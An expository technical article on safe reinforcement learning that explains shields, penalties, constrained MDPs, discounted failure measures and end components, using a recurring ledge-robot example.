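# Learned safety shields for reinforcement learning agents and the failure bounds they guarantee

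## Failure states, learning agents and what a shield does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many steps it learns to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. Programs trained this way have mastered Go and many Atari games, and the method is also used to control robots and as one stage in training language models.

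An agent that learns by trial and error must make errors. These are harmless in a video game, but a delivery drone that flies into a building can't try again. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that avoid such failures, both during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods into three families: designers can shape the reward so that unsafe actions earn low rewards, limit a second quantity called cost, or block unsafe actions when the agent tries to take them. A mechanism that blocks unsafe actions is called a shield.

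### The environment as a Markov decision process

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. A failure state is one the agent must not enter, and the agent cannot leave it once it has entered.

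Policies are usually ranked by their expected return, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

The ledge example illustrates these definitions in an environment with five states. A robot starts at a base and earns reward by making trips out and back.

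| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | go | corridor | 0 |
| Corridor | turn back | base | 1 |
| Corridor | go on | ledge | 0 |
| Ledge | hurry | base (probability 0.98) or failure (0.02) | 5 on reaching base, otherwise 0 |
| Ledge | climb | trap | 0 |
| Trap | wait | failure (0.5) or trap again (0.5) | 0 |
| Failure | none | failure, forever | 0 |

The robot has a real choice in only two places, the corridor and the ledge. Turning back in the corridor is safe and earns a reward of 1 every two steps. Crossing the ledge earns more than three times as much per step, but carries a 2% risk of failure each time. The trap is a dead end, a state that is not itself a failure but from which the robot cannot avoid failing.

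### Learning with and without a model

Most learning methods work with the action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best policy, these values satisfy an equation that ties each state to its successors:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Someone who knows the transition probabilities can solve this equation by value iteration, which starts from any guess, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats until the values settle. In the ledge example with γ = 0.9, the value in the corridor is 15.4 for going on and 13.5 for turning back, so the policy that maximizes reward crosses the ledge every time.

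An agent that does not know the probabilities has to work from experience. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe Q-learning, the best-known method of this sort, as a stochastic approximation of value iteration. After each step the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using the one next state it actually saw in place of the average over all of them. A Q-learning agent never writes down the number 0.02. It finds out about the danger of the ledge by falling off. (There is a middle course, in which the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its data and then plans with the estimates.)

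In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values or represents the policy directly. The agent can then handle far more states than it could visit, but an update for one state also changes the network's output for others.

### Why a penalty does not keep a learning agent safe

The plainest remedy is to make failure expensive. As a statement about the best policy, the one that learning should end with, this works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large the penalty must be in a deterministic environment where a failed agent receives −C at every step from then on. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, whatever the agent does afterwards. The unsafe action can then collect the highest reward r_max for at most H steps before the penalties begin. A safe action, followed by safe behaviour, returns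 at least r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward. The safe action comes out ahead whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.9 if failure follows within 10 steps and about 193 if it can take 50. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) contains a related theorem that, above some finite penalty, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is also optimal when failure is forbidden. That threshold also depends on the longest possible time to failure, the rewards and the discount rate.

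So to set the penalty, the designer has to know a good deal about the environment, including the probability of failure, which the agent is there to learn. In the ledge example with γ = 0.9, a single penalty of 100 on entering the failure state still leaves crossing as the better policy, worth 8.2 from the base against 4.7 for turning back. Turning back becomes better only when the penalty exceeds about 161. If the chance of falling were 0.002 instead of 0.02, that threshold would be about 1,700.

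Even with a correct penalty, an agent can still fail while it is learning. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that ordinary agents avoid a catastrophic action only after they have tried it, so they cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes. A robot on the ledge first falls, on average, on its 50th crossing. Every crossing before the fall earns a reward of 5, so any sensible update rule makes the robot more confident.

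Agents can also forget what they have learned about catastrophes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep reinforcement learning agents tend to return periodically to catastrophic states even on toy problems, because a new policy stops visiting those states and the network forgets them. *Trial without Error* reports a test of this explanation on the video game Pong, in which a separate mechanism blocked the agent's catastrophic actions. Making the agent always take its preferred action did not reduce how often it attempted a catastrophe, but setting the learning rate to zero did. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between a harmless 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, which is high enough that the agent will soon try the action again.

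### Constrained Markov decision processes

A penalty mixes two things, how well the agent does its task and how safe it is, into one number. The constrained MDP keeps them apart. Besides the reward, each step carries a cost cₜ, and the designer sets a limit b. As *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem, the agent should

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

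where both sums run over all future steps. Many benchmark tasks instead limit the plain, undiscounted sum of costs over one episode, and a limit chosen for one scale means something different on the other.

Linear programming solves a known constrained MDP exactly, though Goodall and colleagues put its practical limit at between 10,000 and 100,000 states. For larger or unknown environments, a common approach introduces a multiplier λ and has the agent maximise reward minus λ times the excess cost. After each round, λ goes up if the measured cost was over the limit and down if it was under. This adjusts the penalty automatically, so its size doesn't have to be guessed. The method gives no protection early in training, because λ rises only in response to costs the agent has already incurred. Goodall and colleagues note that such methods often violate the constraint heavily during training as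 the policy swings in and out of the permitted region.

The constraint is also weaker than it looks because it limits only an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as only statistical: for a chemical reactor with a maximum temperature, the constraint keeps the expected cost over many episodes below the threshold but does not rule out overheating in a single episode. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because a policy can satisfy the limit by delaying violations. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 for failure, an agent certain to fail at step 50 has an expected discounted cost of about 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01.

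### The classical shield

A shield acts on individual actions, so it can rule out violations, whereas a constraint only makes them rare on average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

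The construction begins with a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "at the next step". The rule must say that something bad never happens, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" qualifies, but "the drone arrives eventually" does not. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and moves to an error state when they break the rule.

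The next requirement is an abstract model of the environment. It can be very coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. For the tank, the model only has to specify that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. It doesn't need probabilities or any information about the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn.

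The algorithm then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an adversarial environment, which picks any outcome the model allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The algorithm looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues describe a backward search that starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state where, for each action the agent might take, the environment can pick an outcome that leads into the set. The search repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The states outside the set form the winning region. The search time grows linearly with the size of the game.

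Finally, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of the winning region. In the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which as much as 6 litres may flow in and none flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The main strength of the method is that it blocks such actions before anything has gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

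The same procedure takes two rounds on the ledge example. The first round removes the trap, because its only action can end in failure. The second removes the ledge, because hurrying can end in failure and climbing leads to the trap. The base and the corridor remain, since the robot can turn back from the corridor. The winning region is {base, corridor}, and the shield blocks one action, going on to the ledge. The robot is now safe forever, but it earns 4.7 from the base instead of 13.9. This type of shield treats a 2% risk and a 50% risk the same, which is why later designs tolerate a limited probability of failure.

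The construction has two attractive properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the shielded agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, whatever learning algorithm the agent runs and however far its training has got. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield also interferes minimally, in that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, allowing the action would create a risk that no later behaviour could remove. The guarantee lapses if the real environment does something the model excludes. The game counts such an event as a win for the agent, since nobody can plan against behaviour that the model rules out.

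Some rules depend on history as well as the present state. For example, a submarine may have to surface within 30 steps of its last surfacing. An MDP whose states are positions cannot express this rule, because the submarine's position does not show how long it has been under water. Adding a counter solves this. The counter returns to 0 at the surface, goes up by one at each step under water, and switches permanently to "violated" when it would pass 30. Each new state pairs the submarine's position with the counter's value, and the rule becomes "never enter a state marked violated". The enlarged MDP has up to 32 times as many states. The same method handles any safety rule that an automaton can track, including one that Alshiekh and colleagues use in a grid world, where a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Goodall and colleagues state that, in general, a policy's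 probability of keeping the rule equals one minus its probability of reaching a violated state in the enlarged MDP.

### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield, or post-posed shield, lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In the corridor of the ledge example, a pre-shield would offer the robot only "turn back". A post-shield would let the robot choose to go on, then replace that action with "turn back".

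Pre-shields leave the final choice of action to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept a changing list of allowed actions. Several popular algorithms have versions that can. Post-shields work with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can't be listed, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that instead project the proposed action onto a safe one.

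When a post-shield replaces an action, it is not obvious what the agent should learn. Suppose the robot proposes to go on, the shield makes it turn back, and the robot receives a reward of 1. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under either option the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that was executed, as does *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It also helps if the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. In a 15 by 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for corrected ones found the optimal path.

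### The slippery cliff

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that computes shields and attaches them to standard training software. One demonstration resembles the ledge example. An agent must cross a grid to a goal, past a pool of lava, over tiles where it slips sideways with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. For each action, the shield computes the probability of ever ending in the lava if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible, and it blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with a threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each.

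Both shielded agents reached a high reward early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, so it would have looked successful from its reward curve alone, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

The penalty in this experiment was no larger than the prize, so part of the result may reflect a poorly chosen penalty more than an inability to learn. But a heavier penalty can also reduce performance. In a 9 by 9 grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues gave an unshielded agent large penalties for unsafe actions, and it fell short of the maximum reward that both a shielded agent and an ordinary unshielded one attained. Unshielded agents can sometimes learn to avoid failure. When Könighofer and colleagues had a drone deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and received about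 as much reward as the shielded one. It crashed repeatedly before learning this, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

In the lava experiment, the shield also had an exact model, because the toolkit generates the model from the same definition that runs the grid. Few real systems have this advantage. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main downside of their approach, but they consider it unavoidable because, if safety depends on the state, the shield needs information about which actions are safe in which states. When no engineer can write that information down in advance, it has to come from data, which the agent collects in the same environment where it can fail.

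## Failure probability and discounted failure cost

A designer who tolerates some risk of failure has to choose which measure of failure to limit. Four are in common use, and their values for the same policy can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a limit on one may provide little information about another.

All four depend on T, the step at which the agent first enters a failure state. Counting starts at step 0, and T is infinite if the agent never fails. For a given policy and starting state:

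- The probability of ever failing is P(T < ∞).
- The probability of failing within H steps is P(T ≤ H).
- The discounted failure cost is J = E[γ^T], where γ^T counts as zero if the agent never fails.
- The accumulated cost is E[γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + …], which charges 1 for every step the agent spends in failure, discounted to the start.

The probability of ever failing is the natural target for a system that runs indefinitely. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) look for the highest-reward policy among those that keep this probability at or below a chosen ε. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove that this probability follows a simple recursion: it equals 1 in a failure state, and in any other state it is the average of its values over the possible next states.

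The probability of failing within H steps suits a mission of known length. The risk in a given state depends on how many steps remain, so an algorithm has to store a separate value for each state and number of remaining steps.

The discounted failure cost J counts a failure once, when the agent enters it, and gives it less weight the later it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) expresses J in a constrained MDP by splitting failure into two states. The first has a cost of 1. The agent then moves to the second, which has a cost of 0, and stays there.

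Without that device, an agent in permanent failure incurs the failure cost at every step. The series then sums to γ^T / (1 − γ), so the accumulated cost is J / (1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, this is 100 times J, so a limit of 0.01 on the accumulated cost limits J to 0.0001. If the agent can leave the failure state, the accumulated cost lies between J and J / (1 − γ).

### The random clock

J is also the probability that the agent fails before a random clock stops. At each step the clock keeps running with probability γ, whatever the agent does, so it is still running after T steps with probability γ^T. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves this identity for safe arrival at a target, and the same argument works for failure. The clock runs for 99 steps on average when γ = 0.99, and for 9 when γ = 0.9.

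The clock can stop at any step, so J is also a weighted average of the failure probabilities for every horizon:

J = (1 − γ) · [ P(T ≤ 0) + γ P(T ≤ 1) + γ² P(T ≤ 2) + … ]

Wagener and colleagues start from an average of this kind when they define their safety constraint. With γ = 0.99, horizons of 500 steps or more carry only about 0.7% of the weight, so events that late hardly affect J.

### Converting one measure into another

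Since γ^T is at most 1, and is zero on runs without a failure, J can never exceed the probability of ever failing:

J ≤ P(T < ∞)

For a finite horizon there is a bound in the useful direction. On every run that fails within H steps, γ^T is at least γ^H. J is therefore at least γ^H times the probability of such a run, which rearranges to

P(T ≤ H) ≤ J / γ^H

If J = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the probability of failing is at most 0.011 within 10 steps, 0.027 within 100 steps, and 0.20 within 300 steps. From 459 steps on, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

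No proof can improve these figures, because some agents reach them. An agent that fails at exactly step 100 with probability 0.027, and otherwise never fails, has J = 0.01. An agent that is certain to fail at step 459 has J very close to 0.01.

Matching the discount factor to the mission's length solves this problem. With γ = 1 − 1/H, γ^H is close to 0.37 for any long horizon, so the probability of failing within H steps is at most about 2.7 times J. For a 500-step mission, γ is 0.998, and J = 0.01 again guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.027. Raising γ also makes the same limit on J harder to meet, because J rises with γ for any policy that can fail after step 0.

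Over an unlimited horizon, J gives an upper bound on the probability of failure only when J = 0. Ganai and colleagues prove that the discounted cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from that state forever.

### The ledge example

Take the robot that crosses the ledge on every trip. It starts at the base, and three steps later it is either back at the base, with probability 0.98, or in the failure state, with probability 0.02. If it is back, the situation repeats. Its discounted failure cost from the base therefore satisfies

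J = γ³ (0.02 + 0.98 J),  so  J = 0.02 γ³ / (1 − 0.98 γ³)

This gives about 0.395 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.051 for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the clock stops during about 3% of laps and the robot falls on 2%, so the robot falls first roughly two times in five. With γ = 0.9, the clock stops during 27% of laps, so it nearly always stops before the robot falls.

Yet the robot is certain to fall eventually, because the probability that it survives n laps is 0.98ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. It has a 49% chance of falling within 100 steps and a 97% chance within 500.

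A limit on J can be very misleading for a more cautious robot. Suppose that in the corridor the robot goes on to the ledge with probability 0.01 and otherwise turns back. It still falls eventually with probability 1, after about 10,000 steps on average. The table gives J from the base for three policies.

| | Crosses on every trip | Crosses on 1% of trips | Always turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| J with γ = 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.0008 | 0 |
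| J with γ = 0.99 | 0.395 | 0.0096 | 0 |
| J with γ = 0.999 | 0.869 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a constrained MDP with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on J, the robot that crosses on 1% of its trips would satisfy the constraint. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.1, even the robot that crosses every time would satisfy it.

### Arguments over discounting

The main reason for discounting is that it makes learning updates converge. One round of updates replaces each non-failure value with γ times an average of the values of the next states, so the largest gap between any two guesses for J shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. This makes the update a contraction, so exactly one J stays unchanged under it, and repeated updates approach that J from any starting guess.

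Researchers in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the part of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay out of danger, met the same difficulty. Their value function records the worst danger level ℓ that the system will ever reach, and the equation for it is not a contraction. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor in 2019 to make learning from single steps of experience possible. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the resulting equation for a fixed policy, where x′ is the next state:

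V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ · max{ ℓ(x), V(x′) }

Here too, γ acts as the probability that the episode continues. The equation has a unique solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ goes to 1. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the equation's contraction property guarantees that temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, converges to the right function.

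J likewise approaches the probability of ever failing as γ goes to 1, as the first two columns of the table suggest. It might seem that the designer should simply pick γ = 0.9999. But the contraction weakens at the same time. To guarantee that an initial error shrinks by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds of updates with γ = 0.9, 459 with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999. Errors in the learned values also count for more. The bound that *ProSh* (2025) proves on the discounted cost of a shielded agent contains an error term proportional to 1 / (1 − γ), which grows tenfold between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. (Discounted safety is also easier to learn from limited data.)

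A second defence of discounting is that earlier failures may matter more. A robot that would fall after 10,000 steps does a lot of work first, and its owner may replace it before then. The two robots that sometimes cross the ledge have the same probability of ever failing, but few people would call them equally dangerous, and their values of J differ by a factor of about 40. Discounting matters most where every available policy eventually fails, because the probability of ever failing then does not distinguish between them. Ganai and colleagues use a discounted sum of costs for such states, where no policy can guarantee safety. They add that this sum gives a better learning signal than the worst future violation, which does not change when the agent improves any other part of its path.

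Wagener and colleagues point out that the discounted return is a weighted average of the returns over all horizons, so an agent that discounts reward and failure equally weighs both over the same random lifetime. This is a good argument for equal discounting if the agent's working life does end at random at about the rate the discount factor implies. In practice, the reward's discount factor is often chosen to keep training stable, which has no bearing on how bad a crash next month would be. *ProSh* therefore gives the cost its own discount factor, as does *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

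Goodall and Belardinelli object that discounted costs constrain an agent's long-run behavior poorly, and the ledge example supports their objection.

Discounting can also push the cost of a dead end below a shield's threshold. Zhang and colleagues consider deterministic environments in which a dead end always leads to failure within H steps. They prove that the discounted cost from a dead end is at least γ^(H−1) under any policy, whereas the best policy from a safe state has cost zero. (They charge the cost one step earlier than the definition of J above.) Any threshold between zero and γ^(H−1) therefore separates the two kinds of state. But with γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the lower bound is 0.0057, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 could let the agent enter a dead end. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.61. The designer needs some idea of how long failure can take, as with the penalties in the previous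 section.

A limit on J is therefore reasonable for a mission of known length if γ is close enough to 1 for that length. A positive limit on J does not guarantee that a system will stay safe indefinitely.

### Eventual discounting

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) introduces eventual discounting, which keeps a discount factor but still penalizes every failure equally. The paper's tasks are endless, such as repeatedly visiting a yellow zone and a red zone while avoiding a blue one. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a state that marks progress.

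Ordinary discounting can favour a risky action over a safe one, and raising γ does not fix this. In their example, a safe action leads to a good state that the agent revisits every second step. A gamble leads with probability α to a good state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. The safe action is worth 1 / (1 − γ²) and the gamble α / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, the gamble is worth 60 and the safe action about 50, even though the gamble has a 40% chance of failure. The gamble is worth more whenever α exceeds 1 / (1 + γ), and raising γ only lowers that threshold towards one half.

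Voloshin and colleagues therefore multiply by γ only for steps the agent spends in good states, so the time between visits no longer affects the value. The safe action is now worth 100 and the gamble 60, so the safe action correctly ranks higher.

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the idea to failures. Their agent discounts only the steps it spends in the failure state, so a failing run costs 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), whether it fails at step 3 or step 3,000. A safe run costs nothing. The expected cost is therefore

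P(T < ∞) / (1 − γ)

and the policy that minimises it also minimises the probability of ever failing. In the ledge example with γ = 0.99, both robots that cross have a cost of 100 and the one that always turns back has a cost of 0. (The ordinary accumulated cost of crossing on every trip is 39.5.) The price is that the measure no longer distinguishes a robot that lasts 150 steps on average from one that lasts 10,000.

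This exactness depends on penalizing failure. Suppose the robot instead earns 1 for each visit to the base, with eventual discounting on those visits. Its total discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, should approximate the probability of returning to the base forever, which is zero for any robot that keeps crossing. With γ = 0.99, this value is 0.34 for the robot that crosses on every trip and 0.98 for the one that crosses on 1% of trips. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the error is at most log(1/γ) times the average number of good states visited on failing runs. That number is 50 for the first robot, which gives a bound of 0.50, and 5,000 for the second, which gives a useless bound of 50. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that some bad policies succeed so many times before they fail that nobody could tell them from good ones.

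### What goes wrong when γ is 1

Eventual discounting for failures sets γ to 1 everywhere outside the failure state. This gives up the contraction, and the equations may then have many solutions. The robot that always turns back provides a small example. It alternates between the base and the corridor, so its failure probabilities p satisfy

p(base) = p(corridor)  and  p(corridor) = p(base)

The true failure probability is 0 for both states, but without discounting, 0.7 for both also satisfies the equations. A learner that starts with 0.7 will keep that estimate however many safe laps the robot completes, and may overestimate the risk of turning back. With γ = 0.99, the equations give J(base) = γ² J(base), so J(base) must be 0, and a wrong starting value shrinks by about 2% on every lap.

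Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, point out that several earlier papers on temporal-logic tasks set a discount factor to 1 without addressing the fact that the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution. In their three-state example, one action leads to a state of certain success, with value 1. The other leads to a state that loops to itself and never earns any reward. The equation for that state is V = V, so a value of 2 satisfies it as well as the correct value of 0, and an agent that uses the value 2 will choose the loop over certain success.

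Starting from zero helps when the transition probabilities are known. If every state except failure starts at 0, then after n rounds of updates each value is the probability of failing within n steps, and the values rise toward the true probability of ever failing. How fast they rise depends on the environment. For the robot that crosses on every trip, the value at the base needs 228 laps of updates to come within 0.01 of the correct value of 1. If the chance of falling were 0.002, it would need 2,300. With a discount factor, the designer knows the rate in advance. Without one, if the values come from noisy data or a neural network, updates can also pass an error around a safe loop without shrinking it.

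Goodall and Belardinelli check an action by estimating the probability of failure within a finite number of steps, instead of relying on the unbounded recursion. They assume that any action whose risk of eventual failure is too high also has too high a risk of failure within that number of steps.

Xuan and colleagues repair the equations themselves by setting the value to zero in every group of states that the agent never leaves once it enters and in which it never collects the signal. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is then unique and correct even with γ = 1. When the signal is failure, these are the groups in which the agent stays safe forever. For the robot that always turns back, the only such group is the base and the corridor, and setting both values to zero removes all the false solutions. In an unknown environment, the learner first has to find these groups.

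## Recurrent behaviour and avoiding failure forever

An agent that runs forever in an environment with finitely many states must visit some of those states again and again. If it keeps repeating an action there that carries even a 2% risk of failure, it will eventually fail. An agent can therefore avoid failure forever only if it can settle into a group of states where it can stay without any risk.

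### End components

An end component is a set of states together with one or more chosen actions for each state. An agent that takes only these actions can never leave the set, and it can get from any state in the set to any other. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) gives an equivalent definition, in which an end component is any set of states that some policy turns into a recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that an agent with a fixed policy never leaves and in which it visits every state again and again.

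The ledge example has exactly two end components. One is the base and the corridor, with the actions "go" and "turn back", and the other is the failure state by itself. The base, the corridor and the ledge together are not an end component. The robot can move between any two of these states, but hurrying off the ledge has a 2% chance of ending in failure, and climbing leads to the trap. The trap is not an end component either, because waiting there leads to failure half the time.

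The central theorem is that, under any policy, the states the agent visits infinitely often and the actions it takes infinitely often in them form an end component with probability 1. *Revelations* (2024) calls this the fundamental theorem of end components and credits it to Luca de Alfaro, who published it in 1997. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) also credits a 2008 textbook by Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen.

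1. There are only finitely many pairs of a state and an action, so in an endless run at least one pair recurs infinitely often. Every other pair occurs for the last time at some step. After the last of these steps, the agent uses only recurring pairs.
2. Suppose the agent uses action a in state s infinitely often, and a leads from s to s′ with some probability p above zero. Each use is a fresh chance to reach s′, whatever happened before. The chance that n uses in a row all miss s′ is (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With probability 1, the agent therefore visits s′ infinitely often too, so the recurring pairs never lead out of the recurring states.
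3. Take any two recurring states. The agent keeps returning to both, so it keeps travelling from one to the other, and eventually it does so with recurring pairs only. These pairs therefore connect every recurring state to every other.

Steps 2 and 3 establish the two conditions in the definition. Conversely, an agent can stay in any end component it has entered. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) gives a policy in which the agent picks uniformly at random among the actions that keep it there. With probability 1, the agent then visits every state of the component infinitely often.

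The theorem implies that, however the robot chooses its actions, it either eventually falls while crossing the ledge or, from some step on, turns back every time.

An MDP can have a great many overlapping end components, but an algorithm does not have to examine them all. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that each state belongs to at most one maximal end component, which is an end component not contained in any larger one. An MDP therefore has at most as many maximal end components as states.

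### The least possible failure probability

For every policy, the probability of never failing equals the probability of settling into an end component without failure states. An agent must settle into some end component, and if it never fails, that component has no failure states. Conversely, an agent that settles into a component without failure states can never have failed, because failure is permanent.

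To find the best achievable safety, it is enough to ask how likely the agent is to reach such a component:

least probability of ever failing = 1 − greatest probability of reaching a failure-free end component

No policy can do better than the right-hand side, because every run that avoids failure reaches a failure-free component. A policy achieves this value if it reaches such a component with the greatest possible probability and then stays there.

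The second half of that policy is essential. The robot that crosses the ledge on every trip starts in a failure-free end component and returns to it after 98% of its crossings, but it is certain to fail eventually because it keeps leaving the component.

The least failure probability is 0 from the base and the corridor and 1 from the trap. From the ledge it is 0.02, since the robot can hurry to the base once and turn back on every later trip. Each crossing carries a 2% risk of failure, so a robot that keeps crossing forever, however rarely, fails with probability 1. An agent that must run indefinitely can therefore keep its failure probability below 1 only if it eventually stops taking such risky actions.

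*Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) restates a known result that if every state offers finitely many choices, the agent can follow a safest policy by picking, in each state, an option with the highest probability of staying safe forever. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness, and no other policy is safer from any state.

### Cycles, invariant sets and the viability kernel

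Several similar terms describe ways of staying somewhere, and they guarantee different things.

| Term | Meaning | In the ledge example |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | A path that leads back to its starting state | Base, corridor, ledge, base |
| Recurrent class | Under a fixed policy, the agent never leaves and keeps visiting every state | Base and corridor, if the robot always turns back |
| End component | Some policy makes it a recurrent class | Base and corridor; failure |
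| Invariant set | The system never leaves once it is inside | Trap and failure, under any policy |
| Viability kernel | All states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure | Base and corridor |

A cycle shows that the agent can return to a state but doesn't guarantee that it will. The lap over the ledge is a cycle, but a robot that crosses the ledge on every trip gets back to the base with probability 0.98. *Transience in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recurrent if the agent is certain to return to it, and transient otherwise. Under this policy the base is transient. The robot is there 50 times on average, counting the start, before it leaves and never returns. Even the trap has a cycle, of length one, because the robot can wait there and still be in it.

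An invariant set can contain states that the agent passes through only once. Suppose the robot arrives in a van, steps out at the base, and cannot get back in. For a robot that always turns back, the van, the base and the corridor form an invariant set, but the van is not recurrent. Invariance also does not imply safety, since the trap and the failure state form an invariant set too.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure at all times with probability 1. In a finite MDP, the kernel consists of the failure-free end components and every state from which the agent can be sure of reaching one safely. The van would therefore belong to it. The kernel is also the winning region that a classical shield computes, because any failure that an adversarial environment could force within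 finitely many steps has a positive probability. The paper calls an action critical if it leads from the kernel to a state outside it. The robot's only critical action is going on from the corridor, which is the action that the classical shield blocks.

In random environments, researchers use "safe" and "unsafe" differently for states outside the kernel. In a deterministic environment, every state is viable, a failure or a dead end. Zhang and colleagues illustrate dead ends with a car that is too close to an obstacle, at its current speed, for braking to help. The ledge is none of these, because the robot's best chance of surviving from there is 0.98. Zhang and colleagues count every state that is neither a failure nor a dead end as safe, including the ledge. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state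 unsafe if no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids failure, which makes the ledge unsafe. Goodall and Belardinelli define a maximal probabilistic safe set, which contains every state whose least failure probability is below ε, so the ledge is in the set for ε = 0.03 but not for ε = 0.01.

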